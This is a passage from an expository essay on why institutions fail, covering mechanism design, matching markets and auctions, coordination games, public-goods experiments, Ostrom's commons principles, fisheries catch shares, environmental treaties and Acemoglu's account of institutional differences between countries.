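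George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1990 that if participation is voluntary and a public project needs everyone's agreement, the chance of funding it tends towards zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows that the project could make them all better off. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences suggests that this result may help explain why farming productivity grew faster in England than in France from 1600 to 1800. French villages required unanimity to drain marshes or enclose open fields, while English villages did not and made such decisions much earlier. The unanimity requirement can hardly have been the only reason for the difference in growth.

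### Deals that no rules can rescue

Trade in private goods can run into the same problems, even though a buyer and a seller need only agree on a price. Myerson gives an example in which they don't agree. An object is worth either 0 or 80 to its owner and either 100 or 20 to a possible buyer. Each knows only their own value and thinks the other's two possible values are equally likely. Trade is worthwhile in three of the four combinations.

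Suppose a mediator asks for both values and sets the price halfway between them. An owner who values the object at 0 and admits it will sell for 10 or for 50, an average gain of 30. If she claims 80, she will sell only half the time, but at 90, for an average gain of 45. So she lies, and the buyer is tempted to do the same.

To stop the lying, the mediator has to remove the gain from it. Under the best plan that treats both sides alike, whenever exactly one side claims to be hard to please, the mediator sets a price that just satisfies that side and calls off the deal one time in six. The owner then expects 33.33 from honesty and no more from lying. But a good deal now falls through one time in twelve, which lowers the expected total gain from 35 to 33.33.

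The general result comes from Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. They assume that the two values are independent, that each can fall anywhere within some range, and that the ranges overlap, so that nobody can be sure beforehand whether a sale would be worthwhile. No mechanism can then meet all of these conditions:

- Each side finds honesty best, given that the other is honest.
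- Each side, knowing its own value, is willing to take part.
- Nobody outside pays a subsidy.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

By the revelation principle, this result rules out every form of bargaining as well as every auction. The result depends on the assumption about ranges. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, with nothing in between, a fixed price of 2 meets all four conditions.

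In the standard illustration, the buyer's and seller's values are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best possible mechanism then produces a sale only if the buyer's value is at least 0.25 higher than the seller's. A simple game achieves this: each side names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with a value of 0.3 asks for 0.45 and a buyer with a value of 0.5 offers about 0.42, so they miss a gain of 0.2. The expected gain from trade is 9/64, about 84 percent of the 1/6 expected if every worthwhile sale went ahead. Seven in sixteen worthwhile sales fail, but they are the ones with the smallest gains.

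A subsidy could make the remaining worthwhile sales happen. For each sale, an outsider could pay the seller what the buyer said the object was worth and charge the buyer only what the seller said it was worth, so neither could gain by lying. But the outsider would lose the whole gain from trade, 1/6 on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

For decades nobody knew how large the loss could be with other distributions of values. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that the best mechanism always secures at least half of the possible gains, and in some cases barely more than half. Earlier work had placed this worst-case share between 32 and 74 percent. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) finds the same fraction for a wider class of markets, the simplest of which has one buyer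 and one seller.

These results complicate the removal test. If the buyer and seller could see each other's values, the failure would end, so it is technical in the wide sense. But no rule can supply that knowledge without some sacrifice, so the problem has no complete technical solution, though for a different reason from Hardin's. Economists therefore compare an institution with the best result that any rules could achieve, given what people can hide. By that standard, a market that loses 16 percent of the possible gains may have no design fault.

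Enforceable promises would also solve the problem if people made them early enough. In the proof, each trader can walk away after learning his own value. If both could commit before then, they could agree to d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's scheme, each expecting to gain on average, and then trade whenever it was worthwhile.

With private goods, the losses from private information also shrink as the market grows, because each bidder in a large auction has little influence on the price and so little reason to bid below what the good is worth to them. With public goods, the losses often grow as more people take part. This makes it harder to generalise from markets to institutions such as states, whose main functions include supplying public goods.

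### Voting without money

All these schemes use payments to make people bear the cost of what they ask for. Voters ordinarily pay nothing, and voting is harder to protect against strategic behaviour. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that if at least three options can win and voters may rank them in any order, the only rule that always makes honesty a dominant strategy is dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins. The proof is closely related to that of Arrow's theorem on merging rankings.

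Elections are a familiar example of this problem. A voter who believes their favourite candidate cannot win has a reason to vote for the more tolerable of the two front-runners. If enough people do this, the candidate loses because voters expected her to lose, even if a majority would have preferred her.

Elections can still be worthwhile despite the theorem, since a rule can be open to manipulation and still work tolerably well. A designer can also avoid the problem in two ways. The first is to offer only two options. Majority voting then gives nobody a reason to lie, although whoever chooses the two options has a good deal of power. The second is to restrict what people have preferences about. If each student cares only about where she ends up, and not where others go, some rules make it safe for her to rank her choices honestly.

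### The economist as engineer

One such rule underlies the field's best-known success. In *The Economist as Engineer*, Roth (2002) describes how he redesigned the system that gives American doctors their first hospital jobs. In the early twentieth century, hospitals competed for medical students by hiring them ever earlier. By the 1940s they were hiring two years before graduation, when neither side knew much about the other. Medical schools stopped this in 1945 by withholding transcripts and references until an agreed date. Students then held their offers as long as they could, hoping for better ones, and the market ended each year in hasty and sometimes broken agreements.

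In the early 1950s the medical profession set up a central clearing house in which students ranked jobs and hospitals ranked students. The organisers dropped their first method after a brief trial because it gave people bad incentives. The second method filled more than 95 percent of positions from 1951 into the 1970s.

The basic procedure is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. In the version that favours applicants, it runs as follows:

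1. Each student applies to the hospital she likes best.
2. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest, up to its number of places, and rejects the rest.
3. Rejected students apply to their next choice. A hospital may drop someone it was keeping if a better applicant arrives.
4. When the rejections stop, the provisional places become final.

A student loses nothing by applying first to a hospital that will probably reject her, because a rejection doesn't reduce her chances elsewhere. Her best strategy is therefore to rank hospitals honestly, though honest ranking isn't always best for the hospitals. The result is also stable, meaning that no student and hospital would both prefer each other to their assigned matches.

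These properties hold in a simple model, but some doctors are couples who want two jobs in the same city. Each may value a post only if the partner gets one nearby, and in that case a stable result may not exist. Roth found that none of the theorems in his own book on matching applied directly to the market he had to repair. Only the counterexamples did, and they showed that problems could occur but not how often. He and Elliott Peranson turned to historical data and computer simulation, which showed that the worst problems were rare in large markets. The clearing house adopted their design in 1997, and by 2002 it was placing over 20,000 doctors a year. Dentists, pharmacists and clinical psychologists in the United States also adopted it, as did law firms in two Canadian provinces.

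Roth compares this work to building a suspension bridge. The physics of gravity and rigid beams is elegant, but the engineer also has to know about wind, soil and metal. Small details of a rule can greatly change how people behave. Auctions on eBay ended at a fixed time, while those on Amazon continued until ten minutes had passed without a bid. Bidders on eBay waited until the last moment far more often. Roth and two colleagues found the same difference when they tested both rules in a laboratory with the same goods.

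School systems have used the same ideas. Under an older method in Boston, a school gave priority to children whose parents had ranked it first. Parents who ranked a popular school first and did not get a place could find their second choice already full, so they had reason to hide their real preferences. Boston and New York both replaced their systems with versions of deferred acceptance.

Auctions of radio frequencies presented other difficulties. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, began auctioning spectrum licences in 1994. It needed to allocate them well at the start, because the work of Myerson and Satterthwaite implies that a licence in the wrong hands may stay there even when another company values it more. A licence is often worth more to a company that also holds the neighbouring one, which is a reason to let companies bid for packages. But ten licences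 make 1,023 possible packages, and package bids revive the free-rider problem. Suppose a national company offers 100 for two regions that are worth 60 each to two local companies. The local companies could together outbid it, but each would like the other to raise its bid. The FCC's first rules for package bidding were a cautious compromise that limited each bidder to twelve packages.

### Who enforces the rules, and who chooses the goal

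The rules in these cases could be enforced, so the cases don't show that better rules alone could repair most institutions. The FCC had the right to decide who could broadcast, and it could exclude anyone who refused its rules. School districts have similar authority over places in public schools. Hurwicz wrote that without enforcement even the most attractive mechanism "remains a utopia", because even in equilibrium people may gain by making a move that the rules forbid.

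The FCC had trouble with the spectrum auctions despite its authority. Some early bidders used the last three digits of their bids to tell rivals which licence they wanted, until the FCC allowed only preset amounts. In another auction it let winners pay in instalments, and all the major bidders defaulted and declared bankruptcy. In California, economists designed only parts of the electricity market. Wholesale prices were free to rise while regulators held down the price to consumers, and the combination nearly bankrupted the utilities.

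The medical match is better evidence for the design view, because no government forced hospitals or students to use it. A stable result gives people little reason to make private deals, so a good design can partly replace enforcement. In the 1970s, some married couples left the match because it served them badly, and they came back after new rules let them rank pairs of jobs. But medical schools had first made an orderly market possible by jointly controlling transcripts. In *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann (2022) found a similar mixture in computer simulations of simple games, where a planner used rewards and penalties to teach artificial learners to cooperate. Cooperation continued without the planner in some games but needed continuous intervention in others.

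Someone also has to choose the goals. A seller who wants as much money as possible should set a minimum price, even though the item will sometimes go unsold when a bidder would have made good use of it. If bidders' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the item is worth nothing to the seller, the best minimum is 50. A government that wants the item to go to whoever would make the best use of it should not set a minimum. When Britain sold mobile-phone licences, it added a fifth because there were already four established companies and it wanted to give newcomers a chance. Economists criticised the German auctions for possibly deterring newcomers, but those auctions raised more money in total than Britain's. Whether the German auctions were a success depends on whether a government should care more about raising money or about giving newcomers a chance.

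Kidney exchange shows how values limit a design. Many patients who need a kidney have a relative who is willing to give one but whose blood or tissue does not match. Two such pairs can swap donors, and Roth later helped to design systems that find the swaps. A donor could back out after his own relative had received a kidney, and no court would force him to go through with the operation, so hospitals commonly operated on both pairs at once. The United States has banned the sale of organs since 1984, and almost every other country also bans it, so these systems could not pay donors to reduce the shortage. Mechanism design can predict how payment would affect supply, but it cannot determine whether people should be allowed to sell their kidneys.

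Defenders of design can reasonably reply that design can itself produce agreement on ends. In the medical match, students rank jobs and hospitals rank students, which they can do even if they disagree about what a fair medical career looks like or how much young doctors should earn. Kidney exchange is an even better example, since people who disagree completely about selling organs can usually accept a swap. In 2007 the US Congress passed a law clarifying that a swap does not count as a sale.

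A narrow question is easier to agree on partly because it leaves out the harder one. Swaps help patients who have a willing donor, but for patients without one, the dispute about payment matters as much as before.

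## Failures of coordination

Surgeons can keep either side from backing out of a kidney swap by operating on both pairs at once. Few institutions have such a simple safeguard. Usually nobody can make everyone act at the same time or stop people from backing out later, so a group can agree on a remedy for a bad situation and still not get it. On the coordination view, this is why many institutions stay misaligned long after somebody has worked out a better design.

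### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

Two small games show how this happens. In the stag hunt, which comes from a story by the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, two people have made a bargain and each can keep it or cheat. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one player, and the other faces the same choice.

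| Game | Choice | Payoff if the other cooperates | Payoff if the other does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Stay for the stag | 4 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Leave for a hare | 3 | 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Keep the bargain | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cheat | 4 | 2 |

The stag hunt has two equilibria. If each hunter expects the other to stay, both stay and get 4, and if each expects the other to leave, both leave and get 3. If a hunter thinks the other will stay with probability p, she expects 4p from staying and 3 from leaving, so she does better by staying only if p is above 75 percent. Two hunters who would both prefer the stag can therefore keep hunting hare for years because neither is confident enough that the other will stay.

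Shared expectations solve coordination failures, and they can be quite easy to create. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right early one morning in September 1967. The government had to make sure that everyone knew the date, but it hardly needed to give drivers a reason to comply, because they already wanted to avoid head-on collisions.

Shared expectations don't help in the prisoner's dilemma. A player who is certain that the other will keep the bargain gets 3 by keeping it too and 4 by cheating. The solution is to change the payoffs, for example by fining cheats. If the fine is more than 2, keeping the bargain is best whatever the other player does. If the fine is 1.5, a cheat gets 2.5 against someone who keeps the bargain and 0.5 against another cheat, so each player does best by doing what the other does. This smaller fine turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag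 hunt, in which the players need only trust each other to keep the bargain.

The two games can look the same from outside, because people in both are stuck with a result they all dislike. A reformer who mistakes one for the other will waste money, either on building trust among people who would cheat anyway or on policing people who only wanted to know what the others would do.

### Herdsmen, lobbies and fish farms

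The pasture in *The Tragedy of the Commons* is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. In Hardin's example, an extra animal brings its owner nearly +1 and does damage of −1, which all the herdsmen share. If there are ten herdsmen, the owner gains 0.9 after his share of the damage, and the group breaks even. The tragedy begins when the pasture is so crowded that an extra animal does more damage than it is worth. If the damage is 2, the owner still gains 0.8, but if all ten herdsmen add an animal, each ends up 1 worse off.

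Hardin thought it was a mistake to appeal to the herdsmen's consciences, because those who listen leave more grass for those who don't, and suspect that their neighbours privately think them fools. He pointed out that nobody relies on such appeals to stop bank robbers, and he wanted coercion for the commons too. To show how easily people forget the problem, he described how the town of Leominster, Massachusetts, made parking free one Christmas, when spaces were scarcest, by covering its meters with plastic bags as a present to shoppers.

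Population, Hardin's main example, did not turn out as he expected. He wrote in 1968 that no prosperous population had kept its growth at zero for any length of time, and that the freedom to have children would ruin everyone. Birth rates have since fallen below replacement level in most rich countries, largely without coercion. The herdsman's calculation fits parents badly because they bear much of the cost of a child themselves. Hardin argued that the welfare state shifts this cost to other people, but evidently it does not shift enough to produce the result he predicted.

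The economist Mancur Olson had made a similar argument about unions, lobbies and other interest groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), but focused more on group size. Suppose a member loses 1 unit of benefit by campaigning for an hour, and the group gains 10, shared equally. She will campaign in a group of five, where her share is 2, but not in a group of 100, where her share is 0.1, even though the group would still gain 10. Olson concluded that large groups rarely act on a common interest unless they can compel their members or offer them something that outsiders can't have, such as cheap insurance.

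Unequal groups do better because a member who receives a fifth of the benefit will campaign alone, even if the group is large, and the smaller members will let her. This helps explain the pattern Crowe described, in which an industry gradually takes over the agency that regulates it. A few companies each stand to gain a lot by lobbying the agency, while millions of consumers each stand to gain very little by resisting.

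Many readers know these ideas from "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, named after the devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's "Howl". In one example, a thousand fish farms share a lake, and each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so if all of them pollute, none earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700. But an owner who switches off his filter earns $999 and leaves the others with $699, so they have reason to switch theirs off too. Alexander finds the same structure in arms races, corrupt governments and science, and later writers have found it in competition among AI developers.

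Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is more careful about causes. It distinguishes three kinds of failure: decision-makers would gain little from doing better, they cannot get knowledge that somebody else has, or a system is broken in several places, so no one person can fix it alone. Only the third kind is clearly a coordination failure. Missing knowledge belongs to the design view, and poor incentives could belong to either view. Both writers rely on striking examples, which make coordination failures easy to recognise but do not show how common they are.

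### Twenty tokens each

Economists can test these predictions in a laboratory with the public-goods game. In the standard version, each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 to each player, whoever contributed it. A player who contributes g tokens therefore earns

20 − g + 0.4 × (total contributions of all four players)

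Four players each have 20 tokens, which they can keep or contribute to a shared project. Each contributed token returns 0.4 to every player, so the group receives 1.6 but the contributor loses 0.6. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 20. If everyone contributes everything, the project holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If one player free rides by contributing nothing while the other three contribute everything, she earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44 and they earn 24 each. Because a player loses 0.6 on every token she contributes, she earns the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do.

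In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) reported on 112 students in Zurich who played this game with and without a chance to punish each other. The students knew that each condition would last ten rounds. Some stayed in the same group of four, while others joined a new group every round. In the punishment condition, players saw what each member had contributed and could then assign points. Each point cut the recipient's earnings for the round by 10 percent. Assigning three points to a player cost 4 tokens, and assigning ten cost 30. If all three contributors gave a lone free rider three points each, his earnings would fall from 44 tokens to 4.4, and theirs would fall from 24 to 20.

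Purely selfish players would never punish anyone. Punishing someone in the last round brings no benefit, so the threat is empty and nobody contributes. Players who foresee this have no reason to punish or contribute in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The option to punish should therefore have no effect on contributions.

| Groups | Average contribution without punishment | Average contribution with punishment | Last round without punishment | Last round with punishment |
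|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped as soon as the students could punish each other and dropped as soon as they no longer could. In the groups that stayed together, 53 percent of the students gave nothing in the last round without punishment, while 82.5 percent of the same students gave all 20 tokens in the last round with it. The students mostly punished people who gave less than the rest of their group, and punished them more the further they fell short. In the groups that stayed together, players who were punished after giving fewer than 20 tokens gave more in the next round 89 percent of the time.

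Punishment was expensive, however, and at first the groups earned less with it than without it. The stable groups were better off from the fourth round and earned about 20 percent more by the end, but the changing groups gained only in the last two rounds. A few players also punished people who had contributed generously, sometimes out of spite or revenge. This is a bigger problem in some places than in Zurich. When Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran similar experiments in 16 cities, players in some of them punished generous contributors so often that the option to punish hardly helped.

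The results also show that monetary payoffs alone do not determine which game people are playing. Many of the students seem to have been willing to contribute if others did, and to have hated being the only contributors. For such people, the public-goods game is closer to a stag hunt. Fehr and Gächter's (1999) working paper of the same title refers to a model in which a few selfish players can destroy cooperation when nobody can punish, while a few fair-minded players can sustain it when they are able to punish.

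Trust alone would probably not have been enough. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) attributes the usual decline in contributions to people's preference for giving a little less than others do. If everyone gave four fifths of what the others gave in the previous round, an average of 10 tokens in the first round would fall to about 1.3 in the tenth, even though nobody set out to free ride.

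### Commons that last

The Zurich students could punish each other because the experimenters had built punishment into the game. Hardin's herdsmen would have to create their own penalties. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, spent much of her career showing that people in their position often can. For years many scholars had assumed they could not, and had concluded that governments must take over shared forests and fisheries or divide them into private property.

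Ostrom points out in her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, that the police in the prisoner's dilemma deliberately keep the two prisoners apart, whereas fishers and farmers can talk to each other and change the rules. Whether they succeed is an empirical question. Many of them also own the resource jointly, in that they can manage it and keep outsiders away even if they have no right to sell it. Hardin's pasture is a special case because it is open to everyone.

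Ostrom's group screened more than 500 case studies and found enough information on 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of coastal fishers. Of the 25 irrigation systems run by farmers, 18 performed well. The lecture inconsistently gives the successes among the 12 systems run by government agencies as 40 percent and as seven, but either is a lower share than the farmers achieved. The comparison may overstate the farmers' advantage if governments tended to take on the more difficult systems. Among the fishers, 33 groups had informal rules about who could fish and how, and 11 had no organisation. Hardin's prediction held fairly well where users were strangers who could not communicate effectively.

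Ostrom first looked for specific rules associated with success but had to give up. Her team had found 27 different rules about who may use a resource and 112 about what users may take and how, and the rules associated with success varied from place to place. She then turned to more general features that long-lasting systems shared and failed ones lacked, and in 1990 she published eight of them as "design principles".

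Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against 91 later studies. They split three of the eight principles in two and coded 77 cases as successes or failures where they could. The table gives the number of successful and failed cases that met each principle. The totals vary because many case studies lacked some information.

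| Design principle | Successful cases that met it | Failed cases that met it |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Users' benefits are in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most users can help to change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
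| Somebody monitors the users and the resource | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Penalties depend on how serious the offence is | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Small organisations work within larger ones | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

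Every principle was more common among the successes. The most striking contrast was in whom the monitors answered to, which also mattered in two Nepalese forests that Cox and colleagues describe. In one, households hired and paid the guards themselves. In the other, local authorities paid the guards, villagers did not supervise them, and people were starting to take too much wood. Monitoring can also take almost no effort. In a Peruvian irrigation system, farmers water one block of neighbouring fields at a time, so everybody can see who is taking water.

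These figures do not prove that the principles cause success. Cox and colleagues relied on the judgements of the original researchers. Also, a community that already works well together may find it easier to both write good rules and look after its forest. Sometimes causation runs the other way. One study of 95 Indian forests found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was in trouble.

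Critics also say that the principles are too rigid. Herders in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, negotiate access to overlapping pastures as the need arises, so clear boundaries could do harm. Villagers in a Zimbabwean district preferred to spend time reaching agreement instead of imposing penalties. Another worry is that officials or powerful residents can take over a village assembly that looks participatory on paper. But most of the opposition came from theoretical papers, and the studies with field evidence were generally favourable.

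The principles are harder to apply to large groups. Ostrom's cases are mostly small or medium-sized, with users who can watch each other. Small organisations also often depend on a larger one to settle disputes between them. Irrigation communities in New Mexico, for example, still share water under agreements they reached in territorial courts more than a century ago, but countries have no comparable court for disputes over the atmosphere they share.

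### Shares in the catch

Large fisheries need a different kind of rule, because thousands of boats cannot easily monitor each other. If one boat leaves a fish in the sea, another may catch it. Limiting only the total catch protects the stock, but boats then race to catch as much as they can before the limit is reached. By the early 1990s, the Alaskan halibut fleet was landing its whole year's catch in two or three days. Under catch shares, the government sets a total catch and gives each fisher a fixed percentage of it, which the fisher can often sell. Nobody can take another boat's share by fishing faster, and a share is worth more if the stock grows.

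In 2008 Christopher Costello, Steven Gaines and John Lynham published the best-known test of this idea, "Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?" Their data covered more than 11,000 fisheries, 121 of them with catch shares, from 1950 to 2003. They counted a fishery as collapsed when its catch fell below a tenth of its previous maximum. By 2003, fisheries with catch shares were about half as likely to have collapsed as those without.

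Governments do not choose fisheries for catch shares at random, so the fisheries that received them may already have been healthier or better managed. Costello, Gaines and Lynham tried to allow for this by comparing similar fisheries and by following the same fishery over time, and the advantage remained. The effect of the shares is still hard to separate from that of a well-enforced limit on the total catch. Tim Essington's 2010 study of North American fisheries found that catch shares made catches and stocks steadier from year to year but did little to raise their average level.

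Catch shares can also be unfair. Governments have usually given them free to boat owners who were already fishing, so newcomers have to buy their way in, and crews and small ports suffer when owners sell. In 2007 the United Nations Human Rights Committee found that Iceland's system discriminated against two fishermen who had no quota. Hardin expected such objections. He listed ways of limiting entry to crowded national parks, including auctions, lotteries and queues, called them all objectionable, and insisted that people had to choose one. "Injustice is preferable to total ruin", he wrote of private property. But that only shows that some division of the fish is better than none, and fishers who agree on this may still have opposing interests in how to divide the fish.

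### The technological fix

Defenders of the design view can claim most of this evidence, because somebody designed the power to punish, the guard's accountability to the villagers and the tradable shares of the catch. Harré (2025) makes this argument explicitly in *From Firms to Computation*, a theory of how companies might govern AI systems. He calls Ostrom's principles "alignment operators", meaning mechanisms that change the payoffs of a game so that cooperation becomes the better choice. On this view, redesigning the rules can fix coordination failures.

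New technology can change the payoffs too. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge nuclear laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965. In *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (1966), he argued that social problems are hard because many people have to change their behaviour, often against their immediate interests, while an engineering project may need only a few decisions. Once President Roosevelt had decided to build an atomic bomb, organising the work was comparatively easy. Weinberg therefore looked for inventions that need less cooperation. For example, an intrauterine device requires one decision instead of the daily decision to take a contraceptive pill, and safer cars prevent deaths even if people go on driving badly.

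Alexander's lake shows why this can work. Each farm's waste costs its own owner $1 a month as well as harming the others. If somebody invented a filter that cost 50 cents a month, every owner would install it out of self-interest, without an agreement or an inspector.

Weinberg's own examples had mixed results. He believed that the hydrogen bomb might be the nearest thing to a fix for war, although he admitted that the peace it brought was fragile. He also expected huge nuclear plants to be desalinating seawater on dry coasts within 20 years. Desalination did spread, but mostly without the reactors. He conceded that fixes tend to replace one social problem with another and that technology "will never replace social engineering", but he thought that it could give society more time to deal with its problems. The historian Thomas Hughes judged more harshly that "most technological fixes leave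 us in a fix" (quoted in Johnston, 2018, *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*).

Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson offered a way to tell good candidates from bad ones in the journal *Nature* in 2008. They proposed three rules:

- The technology itself must contain most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution.
- People must be able to judge the results by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
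- Research should improve a standardised technical method that already exists.

Vaccines meet all three conditions. A vaccine works inside the body even when the clinic is badly run, people can agree on whether a patient caught the disease, and researchers can build on methods that already work. Methods of teaching children to read meet the conditions much less well, because so much depends on the teacher, the pupil and the school. Weinberg's bomb fails the condition of clear criteria, since nobody can show how many wars it has prevented.

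### Ozone and climate

Countries are the hardest test of the technical reply because no government can force them to keep a bargain. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett compared two environmental treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted CFCs, which were used in refrigerators and spray cans and destroy the ozone layer. Every country has since joined it. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on greenhouse gases for rich countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew in 2011 without penalty.

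The ozone problem was easier from the start. Substitutes for CFCs were within reach, and the largest producer, DuPont, came to support international controls. The American government expected the benefits, chiefly fewer skin cancers, to exceed the costs by so much that acting alone would have been worthwhile. The treaty also changed the incentives for countries with less to gain, by restricting trade in CFCs between members and non-members. Countries outside the treaty lost more trading partners as others joined, and once enough had joined, the rest did better by joining too. Like the fine of 1.5, the trade restrictions turned a prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt.

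Kyoto had no such mechanism. A country that missed its target was supposed to make larger cuts in the next period, but it could avoid them by refusing to take part. Trade restrictions would have been much harder to use, because fossil fuels go into making almost everything that countries sell to each other. Unlike a threat to stop trading in a few chemicals, a threat to stop trading in nearly all goods is not believable.

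Barrett concludes that treaties can succeed even when the problem is hard. Early agreements on oil pollution limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could check. A later agreement had the same aim but relied far less on trust. It required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, so that they no longer had to carry it in dirty oil tanks. Port inspectors could see the tanks, and as more ports required them, a ship without them became less useful to its owner.

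Technology has recently changed part of the climate problem in a similar way. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 percent during the 2010s, so a country may now install them just to save money. Clean steel and cement usually still cost more to make than the ordinary kind, so the old dilemma remains for them. The European Union has introduced a carbon charge on some imports, including steel and cement, which gives exporting countries a reason to charge for carbon themselves.

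These cases remove much, but not all, of the distinction between technical problems and coordination problems. Calling a problem technical in the wide sense assumes that people have to follow the rules. A stag hunt almost meets this condition without outside authority, because people want to follow the rule as long as they expect others to. The same is true when a fine, a trade restriction or a cheap invention has turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In such cases there is little point in arguing whether the failure was one of design or of coordination, since coordination depends on good design.

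The distinction still matters when a rule needs enforcement that nobody can supply. Enforcement is itself a public good. Each villager wants the forest guarded but would rather somebody else paid for the guard. Experiments and field studies show that small groups often overcome this second problem, partly because some people will punish cheats even when doing so leaves them worse off. Harré suggests that competition also helps, because organisations with better rules grow and displace others. Competition can't help the atmosphere in this way, because there is only one and no better-governed rival can replace it.

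The possibility that someone will find a cleverer rule or a cheaper machine is weak support for the technical view unless its defenders can describe that rule or machine. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rule can achieve some outcomes. Even a rule that would work has to overcome opposition from those who would lose by it. Compensation can help, as when the ozone treaty gained a fund in 1990 to pay the extra costs of poorer countries, many of which might otherwise have stayed out. But if the likely losers are already in power and nobody can make them a promise they would believe, a reform may fail even if everyone else is ready to cooperate.

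## Why known improvements are not adopted

Officials can leave a better rule unused for years because they have never heard of it, because they keep putting it off, or because they understand it but prefer the present arrangement, which benefits them. A good report may be enough for officials who lack information, and a change in office routine may help those who delay, but neither will persuade officials who would lose their positions under the reform.

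### Bargains, beliefs and conflict

Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, gives three explanations for why institutions differ so much between countries. One extends an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. Suppose a factory's smoke does $100 of damage to a laundry, and a filter would cost $60. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory will buy the filter. If the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry will offer it between $60 and $100 to install one. The factory installs the filter in both cases, and the legal right affects only who pays. More generally, the Coase theorem holds that people will agree on whatever produces the largest total gain if rights are clear and there are no transaction costs (obstacles to making and enforcing a bargain).

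The political Coase theorem applies the same reasoning to governments. Even a selfish ruler should adopt the policy that produces the most, because he can then take a share of a larger total. On this view, institutions that look bad are usually suited to local circumstances. For example, opening a medium-sized business in 1999 cost over 100 times as much in Nigeria as in the United States, relative to average income. A defender of the theorem would say that Nigeria's circumstances are different.

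Another explanation is that some leaders or voters want good results but are mistaken about what works, so their countries stay poor. The remaining explanation, which Acemoglu favours, is social conflict, in which powerful people knowingly choose institutions that are bad for the country because they themselves benefit.

To choose between these explanations, Acemoglu looked for places with similar circumstances and different institutions. Korea is the clearest case. Until 1945 it was one country under Japanese rule, with a shared language and culture, and the North had more heavy industry than the South. In 1950, after the Soviet Union and the United States had divided it, income per head was about $770 on both sides (in 1990 dollars). By the time Acemoglu wrote, it was about $12,200 in the South and $1,200 in the North. Circumstances can hardly explain a tenfold gap. Mistaken beliefs might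 explain why the North chose central planning in the 1940s, but Acemoglu doubts that they explain why its leaders kept it after it had plainly failed and the country had suffered a famine. But he infers the leaders' motives from their conduct, since outsiders don't know what they believed.

His other evidence comes from European colonies. Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson found that Europeans generally protected property and limited the government's power where they settled in large numbers. Elsewhere they were more likely to impose forced labour and heavy taxes. Disease strongly influenced where they settled. The yearly death rate among Europeans was about 9 per 1,000 in New Zealand, 130 in Jamaica and around 500 in West Africa. Local people had more immunity, so these old death rates should have little direct effect on incomes today. Yet former colonies where more Europeans died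 now have less secure property and lower incomes. The economist David Albouy later objected that many countries in the data had been given death rates from other countries, and that the figures mixed soldiers on campaign with soldiers in barracks. He found the result much less reliable after corrections, but Acemoglu and his co-authors disputed this.

English Puritans founded Massachusetts Bay in 1630, and at about the same time another group founded a colony on Providence Island in the western Caribbean. Massachusetts became an example of good colonial institutions, while the colonists on Providence Island adopted slavery immediately and made their best profits by attacking Spanish ships. Both groups had the same religion and came from the same country, so their institutions probably differed because of what each group could gain.

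Acemoglu chose cases in which outsiders imposed the institutions because cause and effect are easier to separate in those cases. He thinks conflict within a country matters at least as much. None of this evidence explains why the people in power would accept a large share of a poor country's output when they could have had a share of a rich one's.

### A bargain that nobody can enforce

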